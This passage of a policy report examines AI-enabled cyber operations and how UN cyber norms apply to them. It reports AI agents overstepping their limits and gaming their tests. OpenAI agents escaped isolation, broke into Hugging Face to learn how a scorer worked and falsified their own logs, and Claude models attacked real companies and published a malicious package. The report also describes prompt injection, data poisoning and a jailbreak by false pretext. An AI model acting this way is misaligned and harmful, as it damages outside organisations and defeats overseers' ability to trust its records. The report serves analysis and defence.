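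The channel could be most useful when an AI agent from one country breaks into a system in the other without orders from any government. The first government could then explain what had happened before the second retaliated, though the second would still have to decide whether to believe it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis comes. Some contacts listed in the UN's Points of Contact Directory reportedly don't respond, which supports their argument.

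### What governments want from the UN

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026. Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it. Speakers disagreed about whether the UN should do more than host discussions.

The United States firmly opposes global AI rules and bodies that might write them. Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States still takes part in talks. It sent working-level officials to Geneva, where their speaker stressed adoption and economic growth, and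 it agreed to the channel with China.

China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China risks little by taking this position as long as American opposition makes strong UN oversight unlikely. It is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries had signed up to by late July and which will probably be headquartered in Shanghai.

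On 23 September, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. It argued that AI is a matter for the Council because the technology gives more people access to dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise. The limit in resolution 79/325 doesn't bind the Council, which can discuss military AI and pass binding resolutions. But the United States could veto any global AI rules proposed there.

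In Geneva, the European Union asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight.

At the Council meeting, the heads of several American AI companies asked for more international coordination than their own government has endorsed. According to Xinhua, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a system for notifying governments of AI incidents that matter to global security. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share full records of their agents' actions. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could share new vulnerabilities. CERTs already run such channels, but they built them for warnings about software rather than reports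 on how an AI model behaves.

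## AI security, AI misuse and uninstructed intrusion

The company heads who spoke at the Security Council addressed different problems. Neither sharing warnings about software flaws nor recording AI agents' actions would do much to stop a spy from stealing a model.

AI and cybersecurity overlap in three ways. AI security means defending AI systems against attack. AI misuse means a person or state using an AI system to attack somebody else. Uninstructed intrusion means an AI agent entering an outside system that nobody told it to enter. Companies first disclosed serious cases of uninstructed intrusion in July 2026.

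In each case, the victim starts in much the same way, by shutting the intruder out, finding out what it took and fixing the weakness, but the work before and after that differs. Nobody can recall stolen model weights, so most of the useful work has to happen before the theft. When a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the developer can close the account and give its records to the police, who have someone to look for. When an agent leaves a test and breaks into a system without being told to, there is nobody to arrest or deter. The developer has to stop the agent, warn the victim and work out why the agent did it, which requires people who understand how companies train models.

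### Attacks on AI systems

Model weights are worth stealing because whoever runs a copy can remove the developer's safeguards. In 2024 the American research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to steal them and described five levels of protection. It judged that the top level, which would have to withstand attacks by the most capable states, was not yet achievable.

Some developers deliberately publish their models' weights, so other developers can keep a capability scarce for only a limited time by guarding theirs. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The model performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 dates from June, so protecting its weights gave defenders about five months, which is short given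 how slowly many open-source flaws get patched.

An attacker can also tamper with what a model learns. Developers train models partly on text from the open web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker can plant documents that make a model misbehave only when it meets a particular phrase. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 such documents were enough to do this, even in a model 20 times larger than the smallest they tested. Many people had expected an attacker to need a fixed share of the training data, which would mean planting far more documents for a larger model. The experiment only made models produce gibberish, and the models were far smaller than the leading ones, so it does not show whether so few documents could plant more dangerous behaviour.

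Prompt injection is a more immediate problem for most organisations. An attacker hides instructions in something a model will read, such as an email or a web page. The model receives its user's request and the outside material as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the attacker's. In 2025 researchers showed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's internal data without anyone clicking anything.

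Microsoft fixed that flaw, which got a CVE number like any other, but the fix blocked only one route for prompt injection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned that developers may never eliminate prompt injection, so organisations should limit the damage an assistant can do when an attack succeeds. CERTs are used to telling people to install a patch, but there may not be one for prompt injection in general.

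Some attackers target people who use AI rather than AI models. In May 2026, somebody uploaded a fake OpenAI privacy tool to Hugging Face. Martinez (2026) reports in *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter on Hugging Face* that the tool had about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours and installed information-stealing software on Windows computers. Download counts are easy to inflate, so there may have been far fewer victims.

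Organisations have plenty of guidance on AI security. British and American cybersecurity agencies published guidelines for secure AI development in November 2023, and agencies from 18 countries endorsed them. In January 2025 the UK government issued a code of practice with 13 principles, which cover keeping track of models and data, checking suppliers, testing before release and monitoring how a system behaves. The standards body ETSI has turned the code into a European standard, EN 304 223. NIST maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which gives engineers in different countries common names for these attacks.

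Most of this guidance is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and the physical infrastructure behind it. All these documents are mainly about protecting AI systems from outsiders. They offer less to an organization, such as a hospital, that needs protection from somebody else's AI.

### Attacks by people using AI

In the best-known case of misuse, Anthropic noticed in mid-September 2025 that a group was using its programming assistant, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in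 a handful of cases.

The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. They also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to breaking into it. In one sequence Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

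Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a critical discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Security practitioners were annoyed by how little they could verify. Anthropic published none of the usual technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses or samples of their code, that would let other defenders search their own networks. Its report also didn't explain how it had linked the group to the Chinese state. Some practitioners wondered why Chinese spies would use an American service that could watch them when many Chinese models were available. The 80–90% figure is also less dramatic than it sounds, because it excludes choosing the targets and deciding whether to proceed. There is still little reason to doubt that the campaign happened, but outsiders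 have to rely largely on Anthropic's word for its scale and who was behind it.

Later cases have involved more human direction. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, describes a 2025–26 breach of nine Mexican government agencies as more typical. One skilled operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to examine hundreds of servers and refine exploits, but personally directed every stage. Claude Code refused to help at first, but the operator had a live attack under way 40 minutes after the refusal.

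North Korean operatives have used AI to get remote jobs at Western technology companies under false identities. They alter photographs, disguise their faces in video interviews and use coding assistants to hold three or four jobs at once. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, put the total stolen by North Korean hackers in 2025 at about $2.02 billion, most of it from a single exchange. CSIS attributes the same amount to the remote-job operations alone, which is almost certainly a mistake.

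The security company CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by AI-using adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, but CSIS points out that most of them used established methods. CSIS thinks moderately skilled groups gain most, because they can spot a model's mistakes but used to lack the staff to work quickly. The least skilled attackers often can't tell when a model's code is wrong.

These cases fit the view of the Paris Call experts quite well. Rice and Lindsey Curtet wrote in February 2025 that novel cyberattacks "remain unobserved". Even the campaign that Anthropic disclosed relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security tools, though it was new in how little human labour it needed. But the Paris Call experts limited their report to deliberate harmful use and set aside AI malfunctions, so it did not cover intrusions that nobody ordered.

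### Tests of attack capability

Known cases of misuse show only what attackers have been caught doing, and models may be capable of much more. The AI Security Institute measures what models can do with two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. In a cyber range, which is a simulated network, the model has to carry out a whole attack, moving from one computer to the next.

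| Test | What it involves | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Expert capture-the-flag challenges | Separate problems that no model could solve before April 2025 | Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time |
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts, then 6 of 10 with a newer version; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An attack on a network that includes industrial equipment | Mythos Preview: none at first, then 3 of 10 with the newer version |
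| Zero Energy | An attack on a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol: none; GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra: every completed run |

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first results for Mythos Preview. The model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The task was easier than a real attack because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access.

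The AI Security Institute also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models complete reliably, measured by how long an expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer version of Mythos Preview improved on the first without a public launch, which is a problem for a government that plans its warnings around product releases.

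Zero Energy addresses some of the earlier objections because it has stronger security and the models had to find their own way through. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the result as a rapid advance since April. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives its fastest time as 5 hours 18 minutes, at an estimated cost of $50. However, a setup error gave the model a head start, and there was still no security team watching. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience.

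OpenAI's models were tested with their cyber safeguards switched off. The results are therefore better evidence of what someone could do with stolen weights than of what an ordinary customer can do. They also give cyber officials a reason to follow open-weight models, because users can remove any safeguards those models have.

The strongest models still fail some tests. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers, gives the models problems on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39% of the hard problems, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the top category.

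### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running several models with reduced safeguards through ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking exercises. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how some agents got around both restrictions, set up a shared message board and broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took complete control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging system.

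Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work and gave each other assignments. They also interfered with one another, and one agent complained that another had ignored its requests to pause.

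Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, several days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, after agents had also gained control of one of its research clusters, and the next day connected it with the attack on Hugging Face. One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using an earlier message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the board.

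METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Some exercises were impossible because the flaw an agent had to exploit could not be exploited. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Many agents had worked out the correct answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them.

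OpenAI's account emphasizes the agents' search for solutions to their tasks more than METR's does. The two accounts overlap, but METR's better explains why the agents carried on for days after they had the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check the agents were worried about, so the attack gained them nothing.

Some agents recognised that they were going too far. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against its goal. Another stopped because it thought the action would harm real infrastructure, until a second agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. OpenAI acknowledges that its training had rewarded similar cheating, which may have made the behaviour more likely.

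The agents also made the investigation harder. They looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated. Incident responders normally treat logs as evidence, but here the intruder had written part of the log. METR's review was also limited because its team spent six days at OpenAI, relied on AI agents to read much of the material and let OpenAI redact non-public information. METR took no payment, and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report indicates.

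OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It restricted internet access for its agents, delayed some training and put more computing power into monitoring what models write as they reason. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation but argued that no company could make AI safe by working in secret.

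### Intrusions by Claude and other models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude had broken into real organisations in six of them. Four of the six involved the same company. Anthropic later found a seventh run, from January 2026, and a search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

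In every case Anthropic had asked a model to attack a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. The second part was untrue, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the exercises. The four incidents went as follows:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data and deleted records.
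- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.
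- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations in July, neither of the two it could reach had noticed anything. Victims of an uninstructed intrusion may therefore depend on the developer to tell them.

Anthropic changed its view of the models' motive. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, since the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Researchers had re-run the Mythos 5 case, varying the evidence that the internet was real. Stronger evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only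 when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. In July, it had been somewhat reassured that the research model stopped on its own, but in most of the later re-runs that model continued attacking.

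The AI Security Institute had its own incident at almost the same time. In late July, its staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, having deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. The institute's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

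Meta and Google have confirmed incidents too. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* suggests that such announcements may be partly marketing, and notes that nothing would have happened if people had not prompted the models. The second point is correct, since all the incidents described here in detail began with an instruction to hack something, and Anthropic considers similar behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The marketing theory is weaker, because the AI Security Institute has no model to sell and saw much the same behaviour, and the incident embarrassed it enough to pause its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing about two months later with live monitoring and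 tighter controls on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

It is unclear whether newer models behave better. In a simulation based on the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later Anthropic models. But the AI Security Institute reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

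METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst ones, according to The Decoder. So far METR has done much of this work itself. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents, and the AI Security Institute plans a similar review. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that while drafting its OpenAI report it worried a harsh one might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It stands by its findings, but a government accident investigator would not face the same dilemma.

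### Sorting the cases

| Case | Actor | Intent | Victim | Who can respond | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake OpenAI tool, 2026 | Hackers | Steal information | People who downloaded it | Hugging Face, CERTs, police | AI security |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Suspected Chinese state group using Claude | Gather intelligence | About 30 companies and agencies | Anthropic, CERTs, diplomats | Misuse and AI security |
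| Mexican breach, 2025–26 | One operator using Claude and ChatGPT | Deliberate break-in | Nine government agencies | CERTs, police, AI companies | Misuse |
| North Korean job fraud | State operatives using several AI tools | Earn money and gather intelligence | Technology companies | Employers, police, diplomats | Misuse |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | About 700 OpenAI agents | Pass a test; no human intent to attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Both companies, CERTs, AI evaluators | Uninstructed intrusion and AI security |
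| Anthropic's four incidents, 2026 | Claude agents working alone | Complete an exercise; no human intent to attack real systems | Several outside organisations | Anthropic, Irregular, CERTs, AI evaluators | Uninstructed intrusion |
| AI Security Institute tests, 2026 | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agents | Complete an exercise; no human intent to target outsiders | Open-source maintainers and GitHub users | The institute, GitHub, CERTs, AI evaluators | Uninstructed intrusion and AI security |
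| Meta and Google tests, 2026 | Meta and Gemini models | No known human intent to attack real companies | Outside companies | The developers, CERTs, AI evaluators | Uninstructed intrusion |

Three of these cases fit two categories. The espionage campaign was misuse, but it also depended on a weakness in the AI system, since the hackers had to trick Claude into ignoring its safety training. A CERT could help the organisations they broke into, but only Anthropic could make Claude harder to trick.

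The Hugging Face break-in was an uninstructed intrusion that also targeted AI infrastructure. The agents copied private test data and took over part of the research system that OpenAI used to run its models. In the AI Security Institute's tests, an agent also attempted prompt injection by leaving hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools to find.

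## Whether existing cyber norms cover AI-enabled operations

The 2015 report that contains the eleven UN norms does not mention AI. Supporters of the existing framework argue that the norms apply to AI anyway:

1. The norms govern what states do with ICT, whichever tools they use.
2. AI-enabled operations are things that states do, or that other people do from states' territory.
3. The norms therefore apply to AI-enabled operations.

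This view largely holds for spies and criminals who use AI, but it holds less well for AI agents that act without instructions. Even where a norm clearly applies, other governments may be unable to tell whether a state has broken it.

### Conduct, tools and intentions

The norms' wording mostly supports the claim that they govern conduct. They refer to ICT activity in general, so states could apply them to ransomware sold as a service without rewording them. Rice and Lindsey Curtet similarly call international law technology-neutral and think AI is unlikely to challenge it radically, provided governments keep discussing how people use the technology.

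Norm i is a partial exception, because it says states should try to stop malicious tools from spreading. The norm fits malware better than it fits a general-purpose AI model. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to fix flaws in Firefox, and a criminal could use the same model to attack Firefox's users.

A bigger difficulty is that the three prohibitions among the norms define conduct partly by what people know and intend. Under norm c, states should not *knowingly* let anyone use their territory for wrongful acts. Norms f and k cover attacks that a state carries out or *knowingly* supports, and norm f also refers to activity that *intentionally* damages critical infrastructure. The eight positive commitments contain neither word, although norm h mentions "malicious" acts. AI should cause less trouble for these commitments, because a government can share a software fix or protect its own power grid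 without knowing what an intruder intended.

*AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder*, an article on how states use AI in cyber operations, argues that governments don't need new mandates or renegotiated norms where the existing ones focus on "behaviour and intent". The argument holds for misuse, because somebody intends the attack. But when an AI agent breaks into a system without being told to, it may behave exactly like an attacker even though nobody meant it to attack the victim.

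An AI-enabled operation is most clearly state conduct when a government agency runs it. Under the general law of state responsibility, what a state's agencies do counts as the state's own conduct, even when officials exceed their orders. The victim usually doesn't have to prove that the state meant to cause harm. An intelligence service therefore cannot escape responsibility by saying that its AI agent chose the target.

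Legal scholars have written relatively little about whether existing cyber norms cover AI-enabled operations. Boutin observes in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that most of the debate about military AI has concerned autonomous weapons, with little attention to other uses.

Territory is more complicated. A company in one country might run an agent on rented servers in a second, and the agent might attack through computers it has taken over in a third. Norm c applies to all three governments, but all three may be unaware of the attack. The norms can also barely apply to a serious incident. The best-known uninstructed intrusion involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, which are both based in the United States, so it was hardly a matter between states.

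The norms apply to most AI-enabled operations, but governments have said little about how they would interpret them. Only 37 states had published their views on international law in cyberspace by October 2026, according to UNIDIR's *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (2026). Rice and Lindsey Curtet counted around 30 in early 2025. Other governments can therefore only guess how most of the UN's 193 members would interpret "knowingly" in a dispute about an AI agent.

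### Tracing an agent to a state

Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) make the most detailed case that AI agents strain the existing rules in *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper from the think tank Carnegie Europe. They accept that states remain legally responsible for the cyber operations they deploy. But they expect other governments to have much more trouble proving who was responsible when an AI system picks its own targets or escalates an operation beyond its original limits.

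Investigators identify attackers partly by their habits, such as the tools they prefer and the mistakes they repeat. Agents that run on the same model may share those habits, even when different people control them. One person can also run many agents. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days, but only about 17,000 people controlled them. Csernatoni and Pawlak add that agents can produce false signals, including hallucinations, that mislead investigators.

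Rice and Lindsey Curtet give a reason for more optimism about attribution. AI developers can see how people use their models, which has let them trace some hostile activity to particular groups, even before it caused harm. An attacker who uses a model hosted by its developer gives the developer account details and a record of instructions, which ordinary hacking tools do not send to anyone. The developer gets no such record when an attacker runs an open-weight model on private computers. AI may therefore make attribution easier in some cases and harder in others, and the easier cases depend on the developer's willingness to share what it knows.

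Csernatoni and Pawlak mention proposals to give AI agents cryptographic identities and keep logs of their actions that outsiders can audit. A hostile intelligence service would not register its AI agents, but the scheme could still help after an accident. A company could quickly confirm that an agent was its own, which would give the victim's government less reason to suspect a foreign state.

*Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) raises a different problem: nobody may be able to trace an AI system's output to a particular human decision. This is less of an obstacle to holding states responsible than to holding individuals responsible. To hold a state responsible, a victim has to connect the operation to a government agency, or to people acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, but doesn't have to identify the official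 who typed the command.

A private company's agents are harder to connect to a state. Regulating a company, or letting it operate, does not make a government responsible for everything the company does. Csernatoni and Pawlak warn that it will become harder to tell a government operation from a commercial experiment as the United States draws private firms further into offensive cyber operations.

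### What a government should know

Due diligence can make a state responsible even when nobody knows who carried out an attack. In 1946, British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice did not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible in 1949 because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning.

The UN experts' 2021 guidance on the norms takes a similar approach to cyberspace. Once a state knows that someone is using its territory for a wrongful act, or another state tells it so in good faith, it should take reasonable steps within its capacity to investigate and stop the activity.

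With AI agents, the developer usually has the first chance to notice an attack, and the government does not automatically learn what the developer knows. In July 2026, OpenAI itself learned of its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack days after the victim disclosed it. Under a strict reading of norm c, the American government had no duty to act until someone told it.

The EU's position, that states must also act on what they "ought to have known", is more demanding. Before July 2026, a government could reasonably say that it had not expected a company's test to reach the internet. That excuse is weaker now that several developers have disclosed such intrusions. Still, a lawyer could argue that knowing a particular agent is inside a foreign company counts, but knowing that some test will probably go wrong does not.

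### Five hard cases

| Case | Main norms | What states should do |
|---|---|---|
| A state attacks using a foreign company's model | c, f | Refrain from damaging critical infrastructure unlawfully; stop known misuse of their territory |
| A company's agents break into a firm abroad during a test | b, c, h | Weigh the evidence before accusing anyone; stop known misuse; answer requests for help |
| A state keeps AI-found flaws secret | j | Encourage responsible reporting and share information about fixes |
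| Someone tampers with a widely used open-weight model | i | Take reasonable steps to protect supply chains and prevent harmful hidden functions |
| An attack disables a data centre that runs AI services | f, g, h | Refrain from such attacks; protect their own infrastructure; answer requests for help |

### A state attacks using a foreign company's model

In July 2025, Ukraine's CERT detected an attack on Ukrainian victims in which malware used an AI model to write its commands. Csernatoni and Pawlak attribute the operation to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government. The group used a model from the Chinese company Alibaba and accessed it through Hugging Face, an American service.

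Russia is the easiest of these states to assess, because its conduct is the same as if its hackers had written the commands themselves. If they were only spying, none of the eleven norms directly forbids it, but norm f would apply had they used the malware to shut down a power station.

Norm f is less clear if an AI agent exceeds its orders. If a state's hackers tell an agent to copy a power company's files and the agent also switches off a control system, the state could say that it did not intentionally damage anything. This is a poor defence under the law of state responsibility, but the norm's wording gives it some support. The defence would be less convincing if the government already knew its agents were reckless.

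The United States would have to act under norm c once it knew that attackers were using an American service in this way, most obviously by getting the company to cut them off. China's position is different because Alibaba had published the model for anyone to use, and publishing software that somebody later misuses is not the same as letting an attacker operate from your territory. Rice and Lindsey Curtet regard developers' liability for the misuse of open models as an urgent and unresolved question, and norm c provides little guidance on it.

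### A company's agents break into a firm abroad during a test

The main obstacle to applying norm c here is the phrase "internationally wrongful acts". In law, only a state or an international organisation can commit such an act, so on a strict reading the norm does not cover a private company's agents.

The 2021 guidance suggests a broader reading, since it says states should not let non-state actors use their territory for such acts. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential academic study of how international law applies to cyber operations, makes this reading workable by setting two conditions. The act must be one that would have been unlawful if a state had done it, and the consequences for the other state must be serious. If an agent deleted a few database records, that would probably not meet the standard, but stopping a hospital from treating patients might.

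If the victim is a hospital, its government can also ask for help under norm h. The hospital needs the same help whether or not anyone intended the harm, so the lack of a "malicious" act would be a bad reason for the developer's government to refuse.

Attribution can be much simpler when a government runs the test itself. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the British government, and in July 2026 its AI agents acted against outsiders during a test it had deliberately connected to the internet. Britain could hardly have denied that the conduct was its own. If the agents had caused serious harm in another country, the dispute would have been over which obligation Britain had broken.

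### A state keeps AI-found flaws secret

Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model to find 500 serious flaws in common software and keeps them all secret. Under norm j, states should *encourage* responsible reporting and share information about remedies. The norm does not plainly require a government to report flaws its own agencies have found, and an unreported flaw usually has no remedy to share.

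The 2021 guidance goes slightly further by suggesting that states adopt impartial policies for handling vulnerabilities. The United States and Britain have published descriptions of how their agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw. Both governments can still keep a flaw secret, and outsiders generally cannot check the decision. There is no attack to attribute until somebody uses the flaw, and even then victims may not learn that a government already knew about it.

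AI weakens the argument for keeping software flaws secret. A government can justify withholding a flaw if rivals are unlikely to find it, but other countries may find it within months using their own AI models. Stockpiled exploits can also leak. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals, used an exploit widely believed to have come from the US National Security Agency.

A government could instead decide to quickly exploit the software flaws it knows about, before they lose their value. Norm j doesn't prevent that. The norm would be more useful if states agreed on a default deadline for disclosure, like security researchers' 90-day convention.

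### Someone tampers with an open-weight model

Norm i fits this case well in principle, because hidden functions worry buyers of AI models as much as buyers of routers. The 2025 OEWG report also called for the protection of AI systems and training data. The meaning of "reasonable step" is less clear, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code.

Digital signatures can show that a downloaded model is the one its developer published. They would expose an altered copy uploaded by a criminal, but they would not help if someone had poisoned the training data before publication. Csernatoni and Pawlak add that existing supply-chain rules focus on hardware and software components, while an agent also depends on plug-ins and outside databases. An attacker who corrupts a plug-in or database can change the agent's behaviour without breaking into the computer the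 agent runs on.

Intent is unusually hard to prove because a weakness planted in a model can look like an ordinary training error, and even the developer may not know which it is. Responsibility for acting is also divided among the countries where the developer, the hosting service and the users are based. The hosting service can remove the compromised model, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded. A government may help most by quickly warning other countries' CERTs, which it can do without first proving who planted the weakness.

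### An attack disables an AI data centre

Norm f protects a data centre only if it counts as critical infrastructure, which each state decides for itself. Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and the EU's NIS2 Directive covers companies that run them. In countries that have not made such a decision, whether the norm protects data centres is more open to dispute.

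The norm mainly protects services to the public, so an attack on a data centre that helps hospitals read scans is a clearer breach than one on a centre that only trains new models. The same centre may do both and also serve an army, which could make part of it a lawful target in wartime. The EU holds that the usual rules of armed conflict then apply, including the duties to distinguish civilian from military targets and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians.

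An attacker may not know who depends on the data centre. If a hospital abroad loses its AI service, its government may want to invoke norm h, even though the attack happened in another country. The norm's wording seems to allow this, since the hospital is critical infrastructure and cannot work properly, but states have not agreed on this interpretation. A government could reduce the uncertainty by stating in advance which AI services it considers critical, including those it relies on abroad, but this would also give attackers a list of targets.

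### Adapting the norms or writing new ones

Rice and Lindsey Curtet argue in their Paris Call report that governments should first adapt existing cyber frameworks, because AI would change the threats little in the short term and international negotiations are slow and expensive. They recommend that diplomats save such negotiations for severe risks that the existing norms cannot cover.

The claim about threats has looked weaker since the Hugging Face break-in. The argument about the burden of negotiating has held up better, because negotiations have not become any faster. Rice and Lindsey Curtet also made an exception for highly autonomous agents, which now looks prescient. They wrote that such agents would require an urgent analysis of what responsible behaviour in cyberspace means, since the agents' actions may not reflect anyone's deliberate intent.

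The 50 respondents to the consultation, most from Europe and North America, prioritised both expanding existing ICT forums and creating a new global forum for AI risks. The result did not clearly favour adaptation.

Csernatoni and Pawlak are more worried about gaps. They want the EU to push for red lines on autonomous operations against civilian critical infrastructure, hospitals and nuclear command systems. They also want high-risk deployments to require political approval and a written risk assessment. They published the paper ten days before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, so their concern about loss of control did not depend on that incident.

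A red line around hospitals would partly repeat norm f, but it would be stronger if it also covered unintentional damage. The requirement for political approval would add more, because the eleven norms don't cover who inside a government must approve an operation. A minister who has to sign a risk assessment cannot easily blame the software afterwards, although other states would struggle to check that anyone had signed.

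China wants states to respect the existing rules and also to update them. It submitted a position paper to the Global Mechanism in July 2026. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, summarises the paper. According to the article, China wants states to follow the UN Charter in cyberspace, avoid a cyber arms race and refrain from damaging one another's critical infrastructure. As the article words it, the last commitment is broader than norm f because it has no exception for lawful or unintended damage.

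China's most original proposal is a global system for testing how much cyber risk large AI models pose. Such tests would measure a model's capabilities before anyone misused it, whereas the eleven norms mostly concern state conduct. They would help in several of the cases above, but China would have to persuade American developers to submit their models. The paper also objects to technological monopolies and exclusive arrangements. China has an obvious interest in this, since Washington had restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models the month before.

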